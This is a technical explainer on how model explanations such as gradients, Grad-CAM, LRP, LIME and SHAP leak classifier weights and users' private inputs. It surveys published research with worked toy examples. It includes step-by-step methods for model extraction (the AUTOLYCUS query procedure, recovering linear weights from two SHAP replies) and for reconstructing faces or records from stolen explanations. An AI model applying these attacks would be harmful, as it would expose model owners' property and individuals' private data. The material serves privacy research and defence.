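Raw gradient maps of image classifiers look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the derivative for a single pixel can fluctuate sharply between two images that a person can't tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

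With many samples, SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of a blurred copy of the model, in which each output is the average of the original model's outputs at nearby inputs. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns its weights unchanged.

For the previous section's network with one hidden layer, the average works out as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} \Phi\!\left(\frac{A_i \cdot x}{\sigma}\right) w_i A_i,$$

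where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $\Phi(A_i \cdot x/\sigma)$ is the probability that unit $i$ is active after the noise. Far from the unit's boundary it is close to 0 or 1, as in the raw gradient, and on the boundary it is one half.

Blurring prevents the exact search, but every reply still contains the weighted vectors $w_i A_i$. If two points are far enough on either side of one boundary, and far from all others, their replies differ by almost exactly one weighted vector. Sampling adds some randomness. With 50 samples, when the input is on a unit's boundary, the share of noisy copies in which that unit is active has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across queries. If the service draws fresh noise each time, the outsider can reduce this randomness by repeating the query and averaging the replies.

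Large image networks are probably much harder to attack this way. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Noise that large would probably move an image across many cell borders, so few pairs of points would isolate a single unit. Milli and colleagues included SmoothGrad in their experiments with surrogates because real explanations often use a processed gradient.

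### Changing the backward rules

Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer. At a ReLU, it passes the signal on only if the unit was active. *Deconvolution* instead checks only whether the signal is positive. *Guided backpropagation* requires both conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The aim is a sharper picture that shows only evidence in favour of a class.

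*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, until it reaches the input:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{mk}}\, R_k.$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R$ is the amount of the score assigned to a unit. A popular variant counts only the positive contributions. Both rules preserve the total, so the attributions add up to the class score, apart from the effect of biases. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that researchers have recently applied such methods to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

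In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as input times gradient, according to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*. An outsider can therefore undo it by dividing by the input. The other rules give different results, even for the small network that the previous section recovered,

$$f(x) = 3\max(x_1,\, 0) - 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\, 0).$$

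At $(2, -1)$ both units are active and the output is 4. The weighted vectors are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, -4)$.

| Explanation at (2, −1) | Reply | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, −4) | The sum of both weighted vectors |
| Input times gradient, basic LRP, or integrated gradients with a zero baseline | (0, 4) | The same sum, multiplied by the input |
| SmoothGrad with σ = 0.4 | (0.48, −3.37) | All of unit 1's weighted vector and 84% of unit 2's |
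| Guided backpropagation | (3, 0) | Unit 1's weighted vector |
| Deconvolution | (3, 0) | Unit 1's weighted vector, at every input |
| LRP with positive contributions only | (4, 0) | The output, assigned through unit 1 |

Guided backpropagation reveals unit 1 exactly but hides unit 2, because unit 2's output weight is negative. For wide networks, however, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves that with one hidden layer and enough random units, such rules return approximately the input, up to scale. The active units are those whose weight vectors point to the same side as the input. When a rule adds up only positive multiples of these vectors, their components perpendicular to the input cancel and the input's direction remains.

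The theorem covers random weights and holds only loosely for trained networks. But *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) had already concluded that guided backpropagation and deconvolution essentially perform partial image recovery. The person who submitted the image learns little from such a map, but someone who intercepts it may learn what the image looked like.

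LRP with positive contributions loses information about the weights for another reason, which Sixt and colleagues worked out. Each step backwards multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A product of many such matrices approaches rank one, so it turns any starting vector into nearly a multiple of the same vector. The later layers therefore affect little more than the map's scale, which normalisation removes. For one image of a cat and a dog, the normalised maps for the two classes differed by a total of only 0.000371.

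LRP can also reveal something about how a network computes its function, which predictions and gradients alone can't. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this by constructing two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP attributions. An outsider who only wants a working copy doesn't need to know how the original computes its function.

### What the sanity checks found

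If a map stays the same after someone replaces a model's weights with random numbers, it can't contain much information about those weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this test to check whether explanations are faithful, but it also bears on leakage. They randomised an Inception v3 image classifier and several smaller networks from the output layer downwards and compared the maps at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. Their own tests still found that guided backpropagation, deconvolution and most LRP variants ignored the later layers.

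With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation with the original map, computed with signs, fell to zero almost immediately. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, explained this mixed result in a reply to an earlier version of the work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in their images of handwritten digits were black, like the baseline, so those pixels got an attribution of zero whatever the weights. When they left these pixels out and ignored signs, the correlation settled at about 0.4. Multiplying the images by random vectors gave nearly the same correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the input. The information about the weights was in the signs and sizes of the attributions.

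Other researchers have questioned how much the test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when an image contains several objects and only one determines the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that a map of pure noise would get an excellent score. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves strongly active regions in the lower layers intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They accept the test as a way to check whether the weights affect a map, but not as a way to rank methods.

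How much a map changes when the weights change doesn't show how much information it leaks. A map can change with the weights and still be noise from which nobody can recover them. A map that barely changes can still contain usable information if the outsider has the numbers at full precision. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a new LRP variant by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00. Rank correlation ignores scale, so the map's total could still have changed a lot. Shokri and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients support membership inference, though less well than raw gradients.

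### What a heatmap loses

Most of the calculations above need signed, unscaled numbers, which a heatmap rarely preserves. Smilkov and colleagues describe the common practice of taking absolute values and capping the largest at the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels don't leave the rest black. Software often also combines the three colour channels and stretches the result to fill the range of shades. With 256 shades, the heatmap then holds one 8-bit value per pixel instead of three 32-bit values, or a twelfth as much data.

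Stretching the range damages the ray calculation most. In the example above, it makes the maps for $(1, 1)$ and $(1.1, 1.1)$ identical, so their difference is zero. It also removes the total, which Sundararajan and Taly printed beneath each of their pictures because the pictures alone could not show that it fell towards zero as the weights became random.

A heatmap still shows where the large attributions are and roughly how they compare within one image. For methods that multiply by the input, much of the visible structure comes from the image itself. Some displays also preserve the signs of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on top of a retinal scan. Such an overlay also contains the patient's scan, so anyone who steals it does not need to reconstruct the input. A caller who also receives the full array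 of attributions, as on Azure, has the information that the drawing leaves out.

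## What a Grad-CAM map reveals

The methods in the previous section trace a model's output back to individual pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a late layer of an image network and shows roughly which regions of the picture that layer responded to. An outsider can learn little about the weights from such a coarse map, but someone who steals it may be able to reconstruct the picture.

### Computing the map

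A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over an image. For each filter, it computes a weighted sum at every position, which then usually passes through a ReLU. The results form a new grid, the *feature map*, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to all the feature maps of the layer before, and pooling layers shrink the grids. In the last convolutional layer, the grids are small and each cell depends on a large patch of the image. A high value there may indicate part of an object, such as a dog's ear.

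Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn these last feature maps into an explanation in five steps:

1. Choose a class and compute the derivative of its logit $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. The average, $\alpha_k$, is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
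4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

The first four steps give

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k,\; 0\Big).$$

Negative values often belong to other objects in the picture, so clipping them to zero makes the map more useful. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to locate objects and skipped the clipping in step 4, the error rate rose from 60% to 75%. Software usually also scales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

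### What clipping and scaling remove

In many networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, only two simple operations follow the last convolutional layer. The network averages each feature map, then combines the averages using weights $w_k$ and a bias $b$:

$$y = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) + b.$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to any cell of map $k$ is then $w_k/Z$, as Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, derive. So $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$, and the cells of the map before clipping add up to

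$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z} A^k_{ij} = y - b.$$

An unclipped, unscaled map therefore reveals the logit up to a constant, much as integrated gradients do through completeness.

Take a network with two feature maps, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each feature map has an average of 1, so the logit is $2 - 1 = 1$. The Grad-CAM weights are 2/4 and −1/4, which gives

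$$0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

These cells also add up to 1. Clipping removes the −1 and scaling turns the 2 into a 1, so the caller sees a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. Many other weights would produce the same result from these feature maps:

| Weights | Logit | Top-left cell returned | Bottom-right cell returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
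| 2, −10 | −8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows have identical maps, although one of the logits is strongly negative.

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the derivatives to highlight evidence against a class. If a service offers both maps unscaled, a user can subtract the second from the first to recover the signed map, including the negative values that clipping removed.

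Even the signed map does not reveal the individual weights. Doubling $A^1$ and halving its weight would leave the map unchanged, and where several feature maps are active in one cell, the caller sees only their weighted total. This protects the weights only if the feature maps are secret. Developers often start from a public network, and if they retrain only its last layer, anyone can compute the feature maps of any picture. Each cell of a signed, unscaled map then gives a linear equation in the secret weights. With 512 feature maps of 49 cells each, 11 well-chosen pictures could be enough to find all 512 weights for a class, whereas an outsider who sees only logits would need 513 pictures to find the weights and the bias. These figures are calculated from the formula, and clipping would reduce the number of usable equations.

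The sum rule fails for networks that end differently. Suppose the last layer gives each cell its own weight, and the only feature map is a 2×2 grid with a 4 in the top left, a 4 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the top-left weight is 1 and the others are 0, the logit is 4. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.25 and puts a 1 in both active cells, so the map sums to 2 and highlights a cell that has no effect on the logit. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which gives a single 4 in the correct cell. This map is more faithful to the network, and it also reveals the logit.

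### What remains visible

A ResNet for images of 224 by 224 pixels typically ends in 7-by-7 feature maps, so its Grad-CAM map has 49 numbers, and enlarging the map adds no information. The input gradient for a colour image of the same size has 150,528 numbers, 3,072 times as many. The VGG and AlexNet networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used have 14-by-14 maps, or 196 numbers.

A Grad-CAM map shows where the last convolutional layer responded in favour of a class, and a caller who can choose the class can get a map for each one. The map hides the individual feature maps and the evidence against the class. It also contains no derivatives with respect to pixels, so the recovery algorithm that subtracts input gradients does not apply. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), late feature maps tend to carry more information about the class than pixel gradients do. This may be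 one reason why outsiders can use Grad-CAM maps to help train a copy of a model. Outsiders can also use the maps in membership inference.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a problem with Grad-CAM's plain averaging, which makes small objects fade in the map. In the paper's example, three feature maps respond in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, so Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The Grad-CAM++ variant instead uses a weighted sum of the positive derivatives, which gives all three the same weight. The caller still sees a map of the same size, but it contains even less negative evidence. In the 2-by-2 example, the second feature map would get a weight of zero before the maps are combined.

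Guided Grad-CAM, one of the options on Azure, reveals more of the input image than Grad-CAM does. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which partly recovers the image. Selvaraju and colleagues' example for a tiger cat shows the animal's stripes, ears and eyes.

### Reconstructing a picture from a stolen explanation

In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who has stolen or intercepted a model's class probabilities and their explanation, and wants to reconstruct the input picture. The attacker can query the model and has a separate collection of similar pictures, but does not know the model's weights.

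The main example is a model that recognises emotions from faces, which a school might use to monitor whether students are paying attention. A student might want an explanation to dispute the result but also want to stay anonymous. The attacker submits their own collection of faces to the model and records the replies. They then train a second network, a *decoder*, to turn each reply into the picture that produced it, by minimising the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Finally, they feed the student's stolen reply to the decoder.

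Zhao and colleagues compared five decoders, described here in order from the worst reconstructions to the best. The baseline receives only the class probabilities and expands them step by step into an image. The other four use the explanation map. The simplest of these turns the map into a list of numbers and appends it to the probabilities. The next first compresses the map with a convolutional network. The fourth uses a U-Net, a design with shortcuts that pass spatial detail directly from the compressing layers to the expanding ones. The fifth combines the U-Net with the list.

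Comparing the baseline with the simplest of the other decoders best shows how much additional information the map leaks, because the two use the same expanding layers and differ mainly in whether they receive the map. The map clearly helped in this comparison too. The U-Net improved the results further because it is a better decoder; it received no additional information from the service.

The experiments used three main collections: 24,120 laboratory photos of 115 people showing six emotions, 30,000 celebrity photos of 1,000 people, and 70,000 handwritten digits. Zhao and colleagues used half of each collection to train the target model and gave the other half to the attacker. To measure the loss of privacy, they trained a separate classifier on original pictures and counted how often it correctly labelled the reconstructions. For faces, the label was the person's identity.

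Explanations raised this accuracy by a factor of up to 33 with the emotion model. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the baseline must have identified at most 3% of the faces, and random guessing among 115 people would identify about 1%. Six emotion probabilities reveal very little about whose face it is, which left much room for improvement. With a model that identifies celebrities, the probabilities already indicate who the person is, and explanations raised accuracy by a factor of up to 2.4.

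In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2022), reconstructions from both predictions and LRP maps include facial expressions and accessories that are missing from reconstructions based on predictions alone.

### Which explanations helped most

For the emotion model, Zhao and colleagues found the same ranking with every decoder, from worst reconstructions to best: predictions alone, LRP, raw gradients, Grad-CAM and gradient times input.

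Gradient times input revealed the most about the picture in this experiment because it contains the pixel values as factors. Grad-CAM uses feature maps, which are transformed versions of the picture, but adding them up blurs the picture. A raw gradient depends on the picture less directly. In a ReLU network, all it reveals about the picture is which linear region the picture falls in. Raw gradients therefore revealed less about the picture than Grad-CAM did, although they reveal more about the weights.

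The LRP result is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to LRP showing only how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But in networks like theirs, the basic LRP rule gives the same map as gradient times input, which ranked highest. They presumably used a different rule, so their result may not hold for LRP in general. The ranking also depends on what these particular decoders learned to extract. A raw gradient for one of their 128-by-128 greyscale faces has 16,384 numbers, compared with 256 in the Grad-CAM map, and a better decoder might recover more from the gradient.

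Reconstructions were also better when the Grad-CAM map overlapped more with the face and when it resembled the average map for its class. The target model's accuracy made no difference, so a less accurate emotion classifier would not have protected the people in the photos.

### Several maps, or none

Some services let callers ask why the model did not choose another class. The map for each class combines the same feature maps with different weights, so it can show activity that is missing from another class's map. In the 2-by-2 example, a second class with weights of −1 and 2 would produce a map with a 1 in the bottom right, where Grad-CAM had set the first map's negative value to zero.

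Zhao and colleagues gave the decoder the maps for all six emotions, and the improvement over using predictions alone rose from 33-fold to 39-fold. When they supplied a separate map for each feature map instead of the combined map, it rose to 42-fold. The emotion model has 512 feature maps of 16 by 16 cells, so this explanation contains 131,072 numbers, eight times as many as the picture has pixels. Developers might want that much detail for debugging, but ordinary users would have little use for it.

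The attack can also work when the service returns no explanation. The attacker trains their own classifier on their own pictures, computes its Grad-CAM maps, and trains a network to predict these maps from the target model's class probabilities. Given stolen probabilities for a picture the attacker hasn't seen, the network predicts a substitute map, which the attacker passes to the image decoder. This raised accuracy by a factor of up to 2.15 over the baseline.

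The substitute map can contain only information about the stolen picture that was already in the probabilities. It helps because a decoder trained to predict a map first makes better use of those probabilities. A stronger attack than the baseline was therefore possible without explanations, so comparing against the baseline overstates how much extra information the explanations leak. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison across datasets, real Grad-CAM maps did only slightly better than substitutes. Real maps should matter more for the emotion model, since no decoder can reconstruct a detailed face from six probabilities.

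The attacker's pictures can come from a different source than the victim's. A decoder trained on a different collection of celebrity photos still beat the baseline, though by a smaller margin.

### Why the picture leaks more than the weights

In a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, the Grad-CAM weights for a class are the same for every picture. If two pictures produce different maps for that class, the difference comes entirely from the feature maps, and so from the pictures. A decoder can learn which maps go with which kinds of picture from examples, without ever working out the weights. (The models that Zhao and colleagues attacked have two fully connected layers at the end, so their Grad-CAM weights can vary from picture to picture, but the decoder learns from examples in the same way.)

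The attacker also knows a lot in advance. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) proves that reconstruction error has a lower limit, which falls as more information leaks and is lower for more predictable pictures. The theorem concerns leaks from training, but the same principle applies to a stolen explanation. Closely cropped faces are very predictable because the eyes, nose and mouth are always in roughly the same places. The decoder learns this from the attacker's own collection, so the stolen map only has to supply what distinguishes one face from another. Singling out one of 115 people takes about 7 bits, and a map with 256 cells can easily contain that much. To recover the weights, the attacker would have to determine millions of numbers with no comparable prior knowledge.

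The decoder fills gaps in the map with typical features, so a reconstruction can look convincing even where the map contained no information. Identifying someone from a closed list of people is also easier than recognising a stranger.

The size of the maps also matters. Zhao and colleagues chose small networks, with two to four convolutional layers, so that the maps would not be too small. The map from their emotion model has one number for every 64 pixels of the image, whereas a 7-by-7 map of a 224-by-224 image has one for every 1,024. An attacker would probably recover less from a single map of a typical ResNet, though a service that returned maps for many classes could make up some of the difference.

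## What LIME and SHAP scores reveal

Unlike gradients and Grad-CAM maps, LIME and SHAP scores require only a model's outputs, so they also work for decision trees and other models without useful gradients. An outsider could compute similar scores by querying the model, but getting them from the service takes fewer queries and can also reveal something about the background data the service uses to alter inputs.

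### How LIME computes its scores

In its simplest form, LIME draws random points around the input, gets the model's output at each one, and fits a linear model to the results, giving closer points more weight. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores. Suppose each point $z$ is the input $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all points have equal weight. With many points, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

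$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z_j - x_j)\,f(z)]}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z)\right].$$

The second equality follows from integration by parts. The right-hand side is the average gradient that SmoothGrad estimates, so this form of LIME reveals about as much as SmoothGrad does, including the weights if the model is linear.

For tabular data, LIME by default divides the range of each continuous feature into four bins, split at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *CUTPURSE*). Each coefficient then applies to one bin of one feature, so the reply might be "income above 3: +4".

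The toy lender's logit is $2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1$, where $x_1$ is income. Suppose the background incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4, so the bin edges are 1, 2 and 3, and an applicant has an income of 3.5. LIME compares altered copies inside the applicant's bin, whose incomes average 3.5, with copies outside it, whose incomes average 1.5. Multiplying the difference of 2 by income's weight of 2 gives a coefficient of 4, apart from sampling noise. An applicant with an income of 3.1 gets the same coefficient because that income falls in the same bin.

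An outsider who knows the background distribution can recover a linear model's weight for a feature by dividing the feature's SHAP score by the gap between the applicant's value and the background average. Someone who steals a LIME explanation can read directly from it that the applicant's income is in the top quarter.

### How SHAP computes its scores

SHAP compares the input with a reference input. It switches the features from their reference values to their true values one at a time, and records how much the output changes when each feature switches. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

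$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $x_S$ is the input with the features in $S$ at their true values and the rest at their reference values.

Take the small network from the start, $f(x) = 2\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) - 3\max(x_2 - 1, 0) - 1$, with an applicant at $(3, 2)$ and a reference at $(1, 1)$. Switching income from 1 to 3 raises the logit from −1 to 3 if income is switched before debt, and from −4 to −2 if it is switched after. The score for income is the average of these two increases, 4 and 2, which is 3. The same averaging gives debt a score of −4. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference, which is −1 here.

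Calculating SHAP scores exactly for $n$ features takes $2^n$ evaluations of the model, so services usually approximate them, for instance by sampling some of the orders in which features can be added. Services may also average over many reference inputs taken from background data.

For a linear model, the order of switching makes no difference. If SHAP treats the features as independent, the score is

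$$s_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background data. Suppose the toy lender's weights are $(2, -3)$ and the means are $(1, 1)$.

| | Income, debt | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | (3, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Second applicant | (4, 2) | (6, −3) |
| Difference | (1, 2) | (2, −6) |

The outsider divides the differences in the scores by the differences in the inputs to get the weights, $(2, -3)$, and can then calculate the means, since $3 - 4/2 = 1$ and $0 - 3/(-3) = 1$. Two queries are enough for any number of features, as long as every feature differs between them, whereas logits alone require about one query per feature.

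Someone who knows the weights and means can also use the same formula in reverse. From the stolen scores $(4, 3)$, they can calculate the first applicant's income, $4/2 + 1 = 3$, and debt, $3/(-3) + 1 = 0$.

These calculations need exact scores for the logit. If the service explains the probability instead, the function is no longer linear and the formula fails. In a neural network, each score also combines the model's outputs for many altered inputs, which may lie in different linear regions. The effect of a small change in income on income's score therefore depends on an average of several gradients, so the outsider can't isolate one unit as easily as with raw gradients.

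### Using explanations to choose the next query

An outsider can also use the scores as a guide to which inputs to submit next. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) built an extraction attack, *AUTOLYCUS*, on this idea:

1. Submit a few real records and collect a label and an explanation for each.
2. Pick the three features with the largest scores in each explanation.
3. For each of these features, make new records that differ only in that feature. With LIME, move its value just past an edge of the reported bin. SHAP doesn't return edges, so move the value up or down by a fixed step.
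4. Query the new records and repeat, with a limit on the number of records per class.
5. Train a surrogate of the same type as the target on all the labelled records.

One of the test models recommends a crop based on soil and weather measurements. For a record with a humidity of 91.71, LIME returned a bin whose lower edge was 88.5, so the attack's next query used a humidity of 88.49.

The attack often needed few queries. It reached 100% fidelity after 10 queries when copying a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, compared with 246 queries for an earlier attack that traces a tree's branches. For a tree that predicts whether someone has a high income, it reached 93.7% fidelity after 1,000 queries, while the earlier attack needed 18,323.

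These comparisons don't measure how much extra information the explanations leak. The earlier attack is designed to produce an exact copy and requires the service to identify the leaf of the tree that each record reaches, while AUTOLYCUS needs to produce only an approximate copy and starts with one real record per class in the LIME experiments and five in the SHAP experiments. With SHAP on the iris data, a surrogate trained only on the starting records did almost as well as one trained after 10 queries.

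The approach also works less well on images, because a single pixel has little influence on the output. Attacks that train a surrogate to reproduce whole LIME maps have worked better there, according to the later survey by Oksuz and colleagues.

### Do the explanations make the difference?

Magara and colleagues tested which parts of the explanation help the AUTOLYCUS attack. They used six tabular datasets and five types of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For the main comparisons, they trained each target model on ten different splits of the data and changed one part of the attack at a time.

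Their first test replaced the three highest-scoring features with three random ones. Choosing features by SHAP score instead of at random changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and choosing by LIME score changed it by −0.64 points. The effect varied widely between models. On mushroom data, choosing by SHAP score raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule that predicts when it helps.

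Stepping from the edge of a LIME bin instead of from the feature's current value raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41 points on the crop data. One likely reason is that both versions used a step of 1. Changing humidity by 1 hardly alters a record, whereas jumping to a bin edge can move the query to a new region of the input space.

By default, these edges are percentiles of the background data, although Oksuz and colleagues call them decision boundaries. They would stay the same if the service replaced its model, and an outsider with similar data can calculate them. Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations of dataset and model for which the edges had clearly helped. The service's edges did 0.7 points worse on average than edges calculated from the attacker's own data, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to almost exactly 0. For logistic regression on the crop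 data, edges the attacker calculated from just one record in each of the 17 classes raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's.

An experiment in AUTOLYCUS fits this explanation. When Oksuz and colleagues added random noise to the edges, the attack became slightly stronger. That would be surprising if the exact edges contained valuable information about the model.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It calculates its own bin edges, generates varied starting queries, and searches between records with different labels by repeatedly halving the distance. The table gives average fidelity in percent for attacks that use LIME's scores to choose features (first two columns) and attacks that make no explanation requests (last two).

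| Data and model | LIME without edges | AUTOLYCUS with LIME | Own edges, random features | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 39.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Crop, decision tree | 39.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 89.9 |
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 48.9 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 86.1 |
| Income, random forest | 78.9 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 87.5 |
| Nursery applications, nearest neighbours | 80.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
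| Mean of all 30 combinations | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.1 |

The second and third columns are the most useful for judging the explanations because both use the same basic search. Their averages differ by only half a point. CUTPURSE's further gain comes from a better search. CUTPURSE does worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features, where bin edges depend on an arbitrary numbering of the categories.

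Magara and colleagues state several limits to the result. Their attacker sees class probabilities, knows the model type, and has some records from the same source as the training data. When the attacker had records from only about a third of the classes, the service's edges did better by 5.4 points. The experiments cover default LIME and SHAP settings on tabular data, and none of the targets is a neural network. The breast-cancer test set has just 85 records, so one disagreement changes fidelity by 1.2 points.

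The study also tests the scores only as a way to rank features, and AUTOLYCUS discards their exact values and signs. For the linear lender, the exact values and signs reveal every weight after two queries, while the ranking alone would be of little help. SHAP scores could therefore contain a lot of information about the model even though SHAP rankings don't improve this attack.

### Reconstructing a stranger's record

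*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) examines how someone who has another person's SHAP scores could try to recover the record behind them. A lender might, for example, have sent the explanation to another company for analysis. Some software prints the feature values next to the scores, which makes an attack unnecessary, so the paper considers reports that contain only the scores.

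Their first attacker has records similar to the victim's and trains a small neural network on them to turn the service's scores back into records, much as Zhao and colleagues' attacker did with pictures.

The second attacker has no such data and submits random records. To estimate the victim's income, this attacker finds the random records whose income scores are closest to the victim's, and averages their incomes. If those incomes vary too much, the attack gives no estimate for that feature. The method relies on approximating the model as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The score for a feature then depends only on that feature's value and the reference:

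$$s_i \approx f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i^0).$$

Luo and colleagues ran the attacks on explanation services from Google and Microsoft and on IBM's explanation software. They used six real datasets and targeted neural networks, random forests, boosted trees and support-vector machines. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. With 100 queries, the first attacker's estimates were off by about 0.10 on average. The second attacker estimated between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 0.14.

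On one census dataset, the first attack had an error of 0.077, while copying a random person's record gave 0.193. Guessing each feature's median would beat copying a random record, but basic probability theory shows that it can at most halve the error, to about 0.097, so the attack did better than any fixed guess. Luo and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses the victim's prediction instead of the scores, so it is unknown how much more the scores reveal than the prediction does. However, a two-class model's prediction is a single number, which is unlikely to reveal much about 14 features.

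Features that influence the model more are easier to reconstruct. In the credit-card data, the feature most strongly correlated with the output had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.281 for one that was barely correlated. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the information that a score contains about its feature. If the scores and the sampling noise both follow normal distributions, it is

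$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\sigma_\epsilon$ that of the noise. If the scores vary ten times as much as the noise, each one contains about 3.3 bits, enough to narrow a value down to roughly a tenth of its range. For a feature that the model almost ignores, the noise hides the value.

Luo and colleagues withdrew one theorem in a revised version of the paper because its proof had an error. They instead report that no two records in their experiments had the same scores. The attacks and measurements don't depend on the theorem.

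According to the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that an attacker can recover the record without error from the exact Shapley values of a linear regression model. This follows from $s_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, as long as no weight is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because they can learn from their own queries how scores translate into values. In experiments on census, bank-marketing and credit-card data, the risk varied with the model type and the method used to fit the attack.

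The evidence about reconstruction from LIME is mixed. In the census test, Luo and colleagues' first attack had an error of 0.188 with LIME, hardly better than copying a random record, but Toma and Kikuchi found LIME vulnerable to this kind of attack too. The form of LIME may matter. In the default form, everyone in the same bin gets about the same coefficient from a linear model, but the bin narrows down the value.

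LIME and SHAP explanations have also helped attackers with membership inference.

### Inferring race and sex

An attacker may want only one sensitive fact about a person, such as their race or sex. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to predict these attributes from an explanation of someone else's model. They tested GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP scores by averaging gradients at random points between a reference and the input. They also tested integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. They didn't test LIME or the usual versions of SHAP.

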